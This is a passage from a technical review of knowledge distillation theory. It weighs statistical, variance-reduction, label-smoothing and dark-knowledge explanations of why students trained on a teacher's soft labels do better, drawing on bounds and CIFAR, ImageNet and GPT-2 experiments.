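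The result covers a fixed student, but training picks the student with the lowest loss on the data, and that loss may be low by luck. Menon and colleagues add an upper bound that covers every student in a class at once. The expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about $\sqrt{V \log M / N}$, where $V$ is the variance of the student's loss across examples and $M$ measures the size of the class. Lower variance tightens this bound, but a tighter bound does not prove that the student improves. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that the variance result follows directly from a textbook identity and does not explain why the student would become more accurate.

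A simulation in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation* (2021), the published version of the paper, gives more direct support. Menon and colleagues generated data from two overlapping classes in 10 dimensions, so they knew the true probabilities, and trained linear students on up to 500 examples. Students trained on the true probabilities were more accurate than those trained on labels, especially with few examples, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. This setup strongly favours soft labels, because Phuong and Lampert's theorem also applies, and a linear student can recover the true probabilities exactly from about ten of them.

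### When the teacher is wrong

Nobody has the true probabilities for real photographs, so the student has to rely on a teacher's estimate $p(x)$. If $\tilde R(f)$ is the distillation loss on $N$ examples, Menon and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R(f) - R(f))^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}\big(p(x)^\top \ell(f(x))\big) + C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|p(x) - p^*(x)\|\Big)^2$$

for some constant $C$. The first term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the second, which comes from the teacher's errors, does not.

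Suppose the teacher gives "wolf" a probability of 0.6 for the wolf photograph, when the true probability is 0.7. Its squared error is 0.01. The average of $n$ independent labels is unbiased, so its expected squared error is its variance, $0.7 \times 0.3/n = 0.21/n$. The teacher is therefore more accurate only when there are fewer than 21 labels. A training set rarely has 21 labels for one photograph, but a student also learns from similar photographs, so $n$ is roughly the number of examples it can pool.

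Combining the teacher's probability with the labels gives a lower expected squared error than using either alone. With weight $\lambda$ on the teacher, the error is $0.01\lambda^2 + 0.21(1-\lambda)^2/n$. The best weight is $\lambda = 21/(n+21)$, which gives an error of $0.21/(n+21)$, the same as using $n+21$ labels without the teacher.

| Labels available | Error, labels only | Error, teacher only | Error, best mixture | Best weight on teacher |
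|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.0021 | 0.01 | 0.0017 | 0.17 |

Choosing this weight requires knowing how wrong the teacher is, and in practice a developer can only estimate that.

Menon and colleagues' bound also assumes that teacher and student learn from separate examples. A teacher that has memorised the student's training labels would reproduce their noise. *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) bounds the student's error using the teacher's mean squared error, and addresses this problem with cross-fitting, in which a teacher trained on one part of the data labels another part.

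Noise also returns when the teacher gives sampled answers instead of probabilities, as language models often do. According to *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026), averaging $k$ answers per input makes this noise fall as $1/k$ in linear regression.

### Accurate teachers and good probabilities

If the statistical account is right, a teacher's value depends on how close its probabilities are to the true ones, not just on its accuracy. Menon and colleagues tested this by distorting the true probabilities in their two-class simulation without changing which class was more likely. The strongest distortions moved a true probability of 0.7 to almost exactly 0.5 or to about 0.95. The resulting teachers were all equally accurate, but their students became less accurate as the distortion grew in either direction.

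They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100 with ResNets, a common type of image network. Teachers became steadily more accurate as depth increased from 8 to 56 layers, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss on test images. The 14-layer teacher produced the best 8-layer student. In another test, a 32-layer teacher's probabilities had the lowest squared error at temperature 2, while its student did best at temperature 3. On this account, temperature helps by correcting the teacher's overconfidence.

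The match at temperatures 2 and 3 is only approximate, and the tests on real images compare teachers that differ in more than the quality of their probabilities. Menon and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may be loose and that they have no lower bound, so the theory does not prove that a teacher with poor probabilities must produce a poor student.

### Noise during training

The variance in Menon and colleagues' argument comes from which labels a dataset happens to contain. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) adds its own noise because it estimates each step from one example or a small batch.

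A student might give "wolf" a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7. The gradient with respect to the wolf score is the student's probability minus the target. It is −0.1 when the target is the true probability, so the score rises a little. It is −0.4 when the target is a hard label of "wolf" and +0.6 when the label is "dog", so three labels in ten push the score the wrong way. Once the student reaches 0.7, training on the true probability no longer changes the score, but each hard label still moves it up or down.

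Safaryan, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Knowledge Distillation Performs Partial Variance Reduction*, analysed this noise in self-distillation. Let $g_i(w)$ be the gradient of the ordinary label loss on example $i$ at weights $w$, and let $w_T$ be the teacher's weights. In a linear model, the distillation gradient is exactly

$$g_i(w) - \lambda\, g_i(w_T)$$

For linear regression, the student's gradient is $2(w^\top x_i - y_i)x_i$ on the label and $2(w^\top x_i - w_T^\top x_i)x_i$ on the teacher's prediction, and mixing them with weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ gives the formula. The formula's two terms use the same random example, so much of their noise cancels. The standard technique SVRG reduces noise in almost the same way, by subtracting a gradient computed at an older set of weights.

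For a loss $f$ with a suitable bowl-like shape, a small constant step size $\eta$ and a well-chosen $\lambda$, Safaryan and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t - w_*\|^2 \le (1-\eta\mu)^t\,\|w_0 - w_*\|^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{\mu}\min\big(\eta,\; c\,(f(w_T) - f(w_*))\big)$$

Here $w_*$ is the optimum, $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss, $\sigma^2$ is the gradient noise at the optimum and $c$ is a constant. The first term falls at the same rate as in label training. The second is a noise floor that more steps cannot remove. In label training its last factor is $\eta$, so a teacher lowers the floor only if the teacher's loss is close enough to the optimum. A smaller step size also lowers the floor without a teacher, but it slows the descent.

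The noise reduction is only partial because an imperfect teacher's average gradient isn't zero, so subtracting it pulls the student away from the optimum. The best $\lambda$ balances this bias against the noise and rises towards 1 as the teacher improves. Adding the teacher's average gradient back would remove the bias, but computing it requires a pass through the whole dataset.

Safaryan and colleagues confirmed these effects with linear classifiers. In their CIFAR-10 tests, which used features from a pretrained network, a teacher trained by ordinary SGD helped most at $\lambda = 0.4$, while with a nearly optimal teacher, more weight on the teacher was always better. The tests measured training loss, so they show that optimisation improved, but not whether performance on new images did.

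Another theorem covers students that are compressed versions of their teachers, but it allows the teacher to be only slightly larger than the student. In practice, teachers are often many times the size of their students.

### The same student in fewer steps

A small example shows why distillation is faster in Xie and colleagues' first model. Suppose a feature available only to the teacher divides inputs into two equally common groups, and the label is 1 for 90% of the first group and 30% of the second. The teacher predicts 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second. Without that feature, the student's best prediction is 0.6 for every input.

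The labels have a variance of 0.24 around their mean of 0.6. The teacher's predictions are always 0.3 away from 0.6, so their variance is only 0.09. Both students converge to 0.6, but over a long run the one trained on labels needs about 2.7 times as many steps to get equally close. The distilled student's targets are still somewhat noisy because it doesn't have access to the feature that explains the teacher's predictions.

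Let $v$ be the student's features and $h$ the function that turns its score $v^\top w$ into a prediction. Xie and colleagues assume that the teacher has learned the true probabilities, so its prediction is $y' = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$. The best label-trained weights satisfy $\mathbb{E}[h(v^\top w)v] = \mathbb{E}[yv]$, and the best distilled weights satisfy the same equation with $y'$ in place of $y$. Since $\mathbb{E}[yv] = \mathbb{E}[y'v]$, the two equations are identical. The loss is strictly convex, so there is only one solution, and both students converge to it.

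To compare the speeds, Xie and colleagues average the student's weights over the first $t$ steps, a standard way of smoothing SGD. For large $t$, the error of this average is approximately normal with covariance $H^{-1}CH^{-1}/t$, where $H$ describes the curvature at the optimum and $C$ the gradient noise. If $C$ is the noise with labels and $C'$ the noise with the teacher,

$$C - C' = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x)\, v v^\top\big]$$

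The proof splits the student's error on a label into its difference from the teacher and the teacher's difference from the label. The second part averages to zero for every input, so the cross-term vanishes, and $C$ and $C'$ differ only because of the label variance. This variance is small when labels are nearly certain, so distillation then helps very little.

Xie and colleagues extend both results to a fixed dataset on which the teacher has also trained. The teacher's best fit makes $\sum_i y_i x_i = \sum_i y'_i x_i$. The student's features are among the teacher's, so the equality holds for them too, and the distilled and label-trained students again converge to the same weights. With enough examples, distillation very probably has lower gradient noise here too.

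This is compatible with Menon and colleagues' simulation, where distilled students were more accurate on a finite dataset, because the two teachers had different information. The simulation's teacher had the true probabilities, which a student could not have learned from its few examples. In the fixed-dataset theorem, the teacher is trained only on the student's examples, and the part of its fit that the student can use contains the same label noise.

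Xie and colleagues conclude that distillation's benefits lie "in optimization speed, not in generalization". This conclusion holds in their models and is consistent with Busbridge and colleagues' finding that distillation has no advantage in the limit. But it does not rule out a gain in accuracy when the teacher has learned from data that the student lacks.

### Faster training without label noise

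Xie and colleagues' second model has no random labels. The student fits a vector $u$ so that the matrix $uu^\top$ is as close as possible to a given symmetric matrix with eigenvalues $m_1 > m_2 \ge \dots \ge m_n \ge 0$. The teacher is the best rank-$r$ approximation of that matrix, which keeps the $r$ largest eigenvalues and sets the others to zero. Whether the student is trained on the original matrix or the teacher's approximation, gradient descent from a small random start almost surely finds an optimal $u$, which is the top unit eigenvector multiplied by $\sqrt{m_1}$ or $-\sqrt{m_1}$.

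To get there, the student must lose its components along the other eigenvectors. Near the end, each step multiplies the component for $m_i$ by about $1 - \eta(m_1 - m_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $m_1 = 1$, $m_i = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this factor is 0.98, and shrinking the component tenfold takes about 114 steps. If the teacher has set $m_i$ to zero, the factor is 0.9 and the same reduction takes 22 steps.

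The eigenvalues that the teacher keeps slow convergence as much as they do without distillation. Distillation therefore cannot improve the final rate of convergence unless the teacher also has rank 1, and its advantage comes from removing the other components earlier. Xie and colleagues prove that, if the matrix is large enough, the distilled student needs no more steps than the undistilled one, with constant probability over the random start. The required size grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error.

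The conditions also imply that every eigenvalue is more than half the largest, which is unusual for matrices from real data. In simulations with 500 dimensions, distillation was faster when the teacher's rank was close to the student's and the eigenvalues the teacher removed were large. So a teacher can speed up training by simplifying the target, even when the labels have no noise.

### Tests on clothing images and web text

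Xie and colleagues tested this on real data using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They converted each picture into principal components, which are combinations of pixels ordered by how much they vary. The teacher, a form of logistic regression, used all the components, and the students used 100, 300 or 500. In every case, distilled students approached the optimum in fewer steps than students trained on labels, even with the step size that was best for label training. This confirms the theory in a setting where its assumptions roughly hold, since the models are convex and the student's features are among the teacher's.

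The GPT-2 experiment is a harder test of the theory, which predicts that distillation saves more steps on text where the next token is more uncertain. Nobody can observe that uncertainty directly, so Xie and colleagues used the entropy of a trained model's predictions, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens. They divided C4, a large collection of web text, into 13 portions of increasing entropy. On each portion, they trained a medium-sized GPT-2 as the teacher and compared small GPT-2 students trained with and without it. Distillation saved the most steps on high-entropy text.

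The variance argument predicts this trend, but a model's entropy also reflects what the model has not learned, and high-entropy text may differ in other ways that make a teacher useful. The comparison also counts only the student's steps, not the compute used to train and run the teacher.

### Bayesian teachers

If good probabilities make a good teacher, developers should train teachers to produce them. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) develops this idea in theory and tests it. The theory assumes that the student can represent the true probabilities exactly. When the student learns from those probabilities, its gradient at the optimum is zero on every example, so the noise floor disappears. The guarantee then allows step sizes twice as large as the standard guarantee for labels does.

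For an imperfect teacher, Morad and colleagues add random errors with mean zero and variance $\nu$ to the true probabilities $p_k^*$. The gradient noise at the optimum is then

$$\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k \frac{\|J_k\|^2}{p_k^*} \ \text{ with labels,} \qquad \nu\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_k \frac{\|J_k\|^2}{(p_k^*)^2} \ \text{ with the teacher}$$

where $J_k$ describes how the student's probability for class $k$ responds to its weights. The teacher is certain to be less noisy if $\nu$ is below the smallest true probability of any class. However, errors with mean zero cancel out over many examples, whereas real teachers make systematic errors, such as overconfidence. Those do not cancel and give the student the wrong target, as in Menon and colleagues' bias term.

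A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set. It predicts by averaging the outputs of several networks drawn from that distribution, which usually gives more realistic probabilities. Morad and colleagues compared such teachers with ordinary ones on CIFAR-100, using 12 pairs of teacher and student architectures with five runs each. Students of Bayesian teachers trained from scratch were more accurate in all 12 pairs, by 0.8 to 4.3 percentage points. Their accuracy also fluctuated less late in training, by about 30% in one pair.

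Some of these Bayesian teachers were also more accurate, by up to 3.3 points, which could explain part of the gain. But in the pair with the largest gain, the teacher was only 0.26 points better. Ordinary teachers converted into Bayesian ones after training provide a cleaner comparison, because they all lost about half a point of accuracy. Their students still improved in 11 of the 12 pairs, by up to 3.2 points, though in two pairs the gain was below 0.1.

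Better probabilities are a plausible explanation, but averaging several networks also softens the labels, which may help in other ways. Another result fits this explanation less well. Morad and colleagues also tested teachers trained with squared error, which other researchers had proposed as a way to get closer to the true probabilities. These teachers produced worse students than ordinary teachers did in all six pairs where teacher and student shared an architecture family.

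### Which steps fail for deep networks

One part of the argument holds for any student architecture at any stage of training. The cross-entropy gradient is linear in the target, so replacing labels with the true probabilities removes the label noise and leaves the average gradient unchanged.

The step from less noise to a better or faster student relies on assumptions that may not hold for deep networks. Xie et al. assume the loss has a single minimum, but a deep network's loss has many, and less noisy training may lead to a different one, which could be better or worse. Safaryan et al. and Morad et al. also prove versions under a weaker condition that allows several minima, but it still requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far from its lowest value, which rules out getting stuck at a poor solution. Xie et al.'s speed comparison also applies only in the limit of many steps.

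The fixed-dataset proof relies on the teacher being the best fit in its class, which guarantees that the teacher's remaining errors are uncorrelated with each of the student's features. A deep student learns its own features during training, and nothing ensures that the teacher's errors are uncorrelated with those.

Safaryan and colleagues' formula fails at a different step. In a deep network with student probabilities $q$ and teacher probabilities $p$, the distillation gradient is

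$$J(w)^\top\big[(q - y) - \lambda(p - y)\big]$$

where $J(w)$ describes how the student's scores respond to its weights. The teacher's own gradient would use $J(w_T)$ instead. In a linear model the two are the same because both depend only on the input, but in a deep network they differ. Safaryan and colleagues compared the formula with the true gradient in a network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The two stayed well correlated, but less so as $\lambda$ increased.

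## Do the probabilities of wrong answers carry information, or do they only soften the labels?

In the variance argument, a soft label is an estimate of the true class probabilities, and the correct class has no special role. Two older explanations of distillation differ on whether the probabilities of the wrong classes matter.

Hinton and colleagues favoured the dark knowledge explanation, in which the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes teaches the student how classes resemble one another. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) repeat Hinton's example in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*. A network gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7, but a 2 in different handwriting might look more like a 7 than a 3.

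The rival explanation is that soft labels help only because they limit the network's confidence. With hard labels, a network can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident, even after it classifies every training example correctly, which can lead to overfitting. If this explanation is right, any target that limits confidence should help about as much as a teacher's, regardless of how it divides probability among the wrong classes.

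### Distillation as learned label smoothing

Label smoothing is a common way to soften labels without a teacher. It takes a small share $\alpha$ of the probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$y^{\mathrm{LS}}_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the target for the BMW photograph becomes 0.933 for BMW and 0.033 each for garbage truck and carrot.

Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, showed how close this is to distillation. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so if $u$ is the uniform distribution, the smoothed loss splits into

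$$H(y^{\mathrm{LS}}, q) = (1-\alpha)\,H(y,q) + \alpha\, H(u,q)$$

The distillation loss at temperature 1 is

$$(1-\lambda)\,H(y,q) + \lambda\, H(p,q) = H\big((1-\lambda)y + \lambda p,\; q\big)$$

The only difference is that the teacher's probabilities $p$ replace $u$, so Yuan and colleagues call distillation a learned form of label smoothing.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for every $p$, so it cannot show whether the particular values in $p$ matter. Yuan and colleagues add that a higher temperature brings the teacher's probabilities closer to uniform. However, the loss applies the same temperature to the student's probabilities, so even in the high-temperature limit the student has to reproduce the differences between the teacher's scores for the wrong classes. A uniform teacher would instead push all the student's scores towards the same value.

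### Teachers with little or no knowledge

Yuan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence. One of their teachers had an accuracy of only 15.48% after a single pass through the training data. MobileNetV2, a small network that reached 68.38% when trained on labels alone, gained 2.27 percentage points from this teacher, compared with 2.67 points from the same teacher after full training.

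A teacher with 15% accuracy is still fifteen times better than guessing among 100 classes. A network that often confuses one animal with another may still rank animals above vehicles when shown an animal, so the weak teacher could have passed on some information about which classes resemble each other. Yuan and colleagues therefore also made a teacher by hand. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other classes, and applies a temperature of at least 20, which leaves the correct class only slightly ahead.

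| Student | Accuracy on labels (%) | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from hand-made teacher | Gain from real teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 68.38 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 70.34 | 0.49 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| ResNet18 | 75.87 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 1.32 |

The hand-made teacher contains no information about class resemblances, yet it did about as well as a trained network. Ordinary label smoothing did much worse for the two smaller students. The hand-made teacher has both a temperature and a weight, and Yuan and colleagues chose them separately for each student, so how a developer softens the labels evidently matters.

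In *Random teachers are good teachers* (2023), Sarnthein and colleagues trained students to match networks with random weights. A linear classifier could predict the classes better from the student's features than from the teacher's. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite this as evidence that dark knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. The result shows that matching another network can improve features even when that network was never trained on labels. But because it compares the student with an untrained teacher, it doesn't show how much of distillation's gain over label training comes from the same effect.

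### Which part of a soft label helps?

A soft label also contains the teacher's confidence in the correct class, which varies from image to image. Suppose a student gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on two photographs, while the teacher gives it 0.9 on the clear one and 0.7 on the ambiguous one. With soft labels alone at temperature 1, the gradient on the correct class's score is −0.3 for the clear photograph and −0.1 for the ambiguous one, so the clear one counts three times as much. With hard labels, the gradient would be −0.4 for both.

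In *Understanding and Improving Knowledge Distillation*, Tang, Shivanna and colleagues (2020) distinguish this effect from softening and from class resemblances. They prove that if a student fits its targets perfectly, and the class weight vectors in its last layer have about the same length, then the wrong classes that the teacher ranks as more probable have vectors closer to the image's features. This result describes how the student fits its training data, and does not show that accuracy improves on new images.

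To measure the effects separately, Tang and colleagues built partial teachers. One keeps the real teacher's confidence in the correct class and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes. Another gives every image of a class the same target, based on how similar the classes' weight vectors are in the real teacher's last layer.

| Training target | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
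|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 72.51 | 76.34 |
| Label smoothing | 73.87 | 76.83 |
| Class resemblances only | 74.30 | 76.95 |
| Confidence only | 75.08 | 77.00 |
| Confidence and class resemblances | 75.24 | 77.17 |
| Full soft labels | 75.94 | 77.49 |

Label smoothing achieved about 40% of distillation's gain on both datasets. The teacher's confidence alone, without any ranking of the wrong classes, achieved 75% of the gain on CIFAR-100 and 57% on ImageNet. So a teacher can provide useful information beyond softening even without the ranking, which is what dark knowledge usually means. When there are only two classes, as in the 2006 experiments on model compression, the teacher's information must be of this kind, because there is only one wrong class and so nothing to rank.

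Full soft labels did better than the two partial teachers combined, perhaps because they also show which classes an individual image resembles. Not all of the wrong-class probabilities were useful, though. Keeping only the 25 largest probabilities on CIFAR-100, or the 500 largest on ImageNet, and spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other classes gave slightly higher accuracy than full soft labels.

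Tang and colleagues also generated artificial data with 50 classes in ten groups, to control how similar the classes within each group were. When the classes were unrelated, the confidence-only teacher raised accuracy from 38.5% to 57.1%, while full soft labels raised it to 56.0%. When the classes within each group were similar, full soft labels reached 57.7% and the confidence-only teacher 56.3%. Full soft labels should do better here if dark knowledge helps, but the difference is small compared with the total gain. Even the resemblance-only teacher reached 51.9% on unrelated classes, where there were no resemblances to teach, so much of the gain probably came from softening the labels.

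### Do teachers trained on smoothed labels produce worse students?

A network trained on smoothed labels is often more accurate than one trained on hard labels, but its training targets give every wrong class the same probability. If dark knowledge matters, such a network should be a worse teacher.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that label smoothing can improve a teacher but make its student worse. On MNIST, a teacher trained with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student had 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the teacher's error to 0.59% but raised the student's to 0.91%. Smoothing had packed the network's representations of each class's training images into a tight cluster, roughly equally far from every other class. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, they estimated how much the difference between two classes'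 scores revealed about which training image the network had received. With smoothing, this fell almost to one bit late in training, just enough to tell the two classes apart. Tang and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where smoothing raised the teacher's accuracy by 1.3 points and lowered the student's by 1.0.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*. Smoothing the teacher's labels raised the student's accuracy from 71.4% to 71.8% on ImageNet and from 77.1% to 78.4% on bird photographs. They argue that smoothing mostly erases resemblances between very different classes, such as a poodle and a tench, which are easy to tell apart anyway. It also separates similar classes, such as toy and miniature poodles. In the bird test, however, the smoothed teacher was 1.6 points more accurate,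 which could explain the student's improvement.

Shen and colleagues had used temperature 1, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues suspected that this explained the disagreement. With a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet, they found that training the teacher on smoothed labels raised the student's accuracy by 0.07 points at temperature 1, but lowered it by 2.9 points at temperature 2 and 3.0 at temperature 3. At higher temperatures, the student's features for similar classes moved back towards each other, undoing the separation Shen and colleagues had described. The pattern was less clear for a ResNet-50 student, which still gained 0.4 points at temperature 3 from a teacher trained on smoothed labels.

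Temperature can explain the MNIST result, because Müller and colleagues trained that student with squared error on the scores, which is equivalent to a high temperature. It doesn't explain their CIFAR-10 test, where they distilled from smoothed teachers at temperature 1. Those students did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes worse, whereas students of ordinary teachers did better. Müller and colleagues smoothed more heavily in this test, with $\alpha$ of at least 0.15 rather than the usual 0.1, which may have erased more of the resemblances.

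Shen and colleagues' results are only weak evidence against dark knowledge, because small probabilities barely affect training at temperature 1. At higher temperatures, smoothed teachers usually did worse. Smoothing may still be useful for other reasons. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) studied it as a remedy for incorrect labels in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* and, according to Shen and colleagues, found that a smoothed teacher helps when the training data are noisy.

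### Students with a tenth of the data

In the experiments on real images so far, student and teacher learned from the same images. Lanzillotta and colleagues varied how many of the teacher's images the student received. For CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet18 teacher on the full training set and ResNet18 students on random fractions of it. The students learned from hard labels, the teacher's soft labels, or Yuan and colleagues' hand-made teacher, which served as the label-smoothing baseline. They averaged the results over five random starts.

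| Share of the teacher's data | Accuracy with labels (%) | Points added by smoothing | Points added by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4 | 0.4 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2 | 0.5 | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7 | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The exact shares, before rounding, are 2.4%, 12%, 24%, 48% and 96%. A distilled student with 48% of the data was as accurate as a label-trained student with 96%.

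This is strong evidence that smoothing is not the whole explanation. A smoothed target depends only on the label, so it adds no information about the image. If soft labels helped only by being soft, the two gains should have stayed close at every dataset size. On the full dataset they differ by 1.6 points, which helps explain why earlier experiments did not settle the question.

Lanzillotta and colleagues took the smoothing weight of 0.1 from Yuan and colleagues and did not retune it for small datasets. Better tuning might have helped the baseline, but it probably would not have closed a gap of 25 points. On CIFAR-10, smoothing slightly reduced accuracy at every fraction below the full dataset, while distillation added 6.0 points with 10% of the data.

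Other tests in the same study suggest that the probabilities matter. Students gained less when they received only the teacher's top choice as a hard label, especially with little data, and higher temperatures increased the gain. On images, distilled students had features more similar to the teacher's than label-trained students, although on text the similarity was often lower. None of these tests separates the effect of the teacher's ranking of the wrong classes from the effect of its confidence in the correct one. Training students on a tenth of the data with Tang and colleagues' partial teachers would separate the two.

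The teacher here has learned from up to forty times as many images as the student, so the large gains don't contradict Xie and colleagues' fixed-dataset theorem. In that theorem, teacher and student share their examples, and distillation changes only the speed of training. Only the 2.1-point gain on nearly the full dataset needs another explanation, such as the different features that deep networks learn.

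Distillation's advantage over training on labels disappears when the student has more data than the teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this with about six million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 and found that training on labels eventually overtook distillation, as Menon and colleagues' error bound predicts.

Students larger than their teachers reached the crossover with less data. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that the crossover point is inversely proportional to the student's size relative to the teacher's, but their results support only the direction of the effect. On the synthetic images, a student the same size as its teacher reached the crossover with about as much data as the teacher had, and a student 77 times larger reached it with about 0.7 times as much. Inverse proportionality would predict about 0.013 times as much for the larger student.

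### Answers the student never saw

Experiments on natural images do not establish whether the student has learned something specific to the teacher or just a general pattern. Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments with memorised random labels remove this ambiguity, because the labels of the student's own training examples, however they are smoothed, carry no information about the labels of other examples.

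When a linear teacher separates two classes, its soft labels for some inputs can reveal the labels it memorised for others. A linear teacher with $d$ weights can memorise random labels for up to about $2d$ inputs. A student given the teacher's exact scores for at least $d$ of them can solve for all the weights, as in Phuong and Lampert's theorem. With 1,000 weights, a teacher could memorise 1,500 labels, and a student given scores for 1,200 of the inputs would recover the other 300 labels exactly.

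Behrens and Zdeborová also tested networks with a hidden layer and many classes. When they removed all examples of one class from the student's training set but left its probabilities in the soft labels of other examples, the student still did better than chance on held-out members of that class. Removing a class's probabilities did far more damage than removing its examples. Removing the smallest probabilities from every soft label also reduced accuracy, in contrast to Tang and colleagues' results on natural images. Small probabilities may be mostly noise for recognising an object but useful for reconstructing what a particular network has memorised.

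The effect also appeared in a language model. Behrens and Zdeborová fine-tuned GPT-2 to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on the model's soft labels for 80% of the sequences gave the correct class for 65.2% of the rest, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Learning this much from a teacher does not always help. In another test, a small transformer had memorised examples of addition modulo 113 without finding the rule. At temperature 10, its students recovered the memorised answers but did not find the rule, even after training five times as long as the teacher. At temperature 0.1, where the soft labels were almost hard, students with enough examples found the rule.

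### What a theorem would have to state

In the linear example with random labels, the teacher's probabilities provably carry information and don't only soften the labels. A student trained on labels has an expected accuracy of exactly 50% on the 300 held-out labels, with or without smoothing, because those labels are independent of its training data. The distilled student's accuracy on them is 100%. But this result concerns memorised labels rather than new inputs, and with only two classes, all the information is in the teacher's confidence.

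For natural data, a theorem would need to compare the expected error $R$ on new inputs. Let $f_\alpha$ be a student trained on smoothed labels, $f_c$ one trained on targets that keep only the teacher's confidence in the correct class, and $f_p$ one trained on full soft labels. Showing that the teacher provides more than softening requires a positive $\Delta$ with

$$\min_\alpha \mathbb{E}[R(f_\alpha)] - \mathbb{E}[R(f_p)] \ge \Delta$$

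The minimum is needed because a badly tuned label-smoothing baseline is easy to beat. The proof would also need a lower bound on the error of every student trained with label smoothing.

Even this would not establish dark knowledge, because the teacher's confidence could account for all of $\Delta$. A proof would also need a second inequality, in which $\mathbb{E}[R(f_c)]$ exceeds $\mathbb{E}[R(f_p)]$ by a definite amount. That amount should depend on something measurable, such as how similar the classes are, and the theorem should cover students that learn their own features.

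A proof that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information would also have to specify which data the teacher has seen, because the student's gain over smoothed labels could otherwise come entirely from examples that the student lacks. A proof of the label-smoothing account would need an upper limit on how much any teacher trained on the student's own data can improve on the best smoothed labels. On CIFAR-100, that limit could not be much below the 1.6-point gain that Lanzillotta and colleagues measured, unless better tuning of the smoothing eliminates that gain.

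## Can distillation teach features that a student would not learn from labels?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the student's features are fixed in advance, but real networks learn their features during training. A network can fit every training label and still miss features that would help on new inputs, so a teacher might lead it to a better solution on the same data.

### Several ways to recognise a car

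*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) starts from a puzzle about ensembles. Ten networks that differ only in their random starting weights are about equally accurate, yet the average of their outputs is much more accurate, and a single student trained to match that average can learn much of the improvement. The student has the same architecture as the ten networks, so each of them could have represented the better solution, but none learned it from the labels.

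Their explanation is that the data are multi-view, meaning that most inputs show several features, any of which is enough to identify the class. Suppose the classes are cars, which have wheels and headlights, and cats, which have eyes and ears. In each class, 80% of the photographs show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. Each photograph also contains one of the other class's features at a tenth of the normal strength. For example, a car's headlights might look slightly like a cat's eyes.

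A network trained on labels quickly learns one feature for each class, say wheels for cars and ears for cats. That is enough to classify 90% of the training photographs, which then contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The other 10% are too few for the network to learn headlights or eyes, so it memorises them from the noise in each photograph. It reaches 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new photographs.

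A network's random starting weights determine whether it learns to recognize cars by their wheels or their headlights. If the two are equally likely, the chance that ten networks all learn the same feature is about 0.2%, so their average almost certainly responds to both.

Suppose a photograph of a car contains a trace of a cat's eyes. The ensemble scores car and cat in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a network that has learned to detect ears but not eyes gives "cat" a score of zero. That network already predicts the hard label correctly, so training on labels would barely change it. To match the ensemble's soft labels across many photographs, however, it must learn to detect eyes.

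With 1,000 photographs of each class, a student trained on labels needs the eye feature only for the 100 cats without visible ears. Under distillation, about 500 car photographs also push the student to learn it. This is a precise version of dark knowledge, in which the small probability the teacher gives to "cat" on a car photograph helps the student recognise cats.

### The data model and the theorems

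In the general model there are $k$ classes, and an input is a list of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers. Class $j$ has two features, the unit vectors $v_{j,1}$ and $v_{j,2}$, and all $2k$ features are perpendicular to one another. A patch that contains feature $v$ has the form

$$x_p = z_p\, v + \sum_{v'} \alpha_{p,v'}\, v' + \xi_p$$

where $z_p$ is the strength of the feature, the weights $\alpha_{p,v'}$ add a little of every feature as noise, and $\xi_p$ is random noise.

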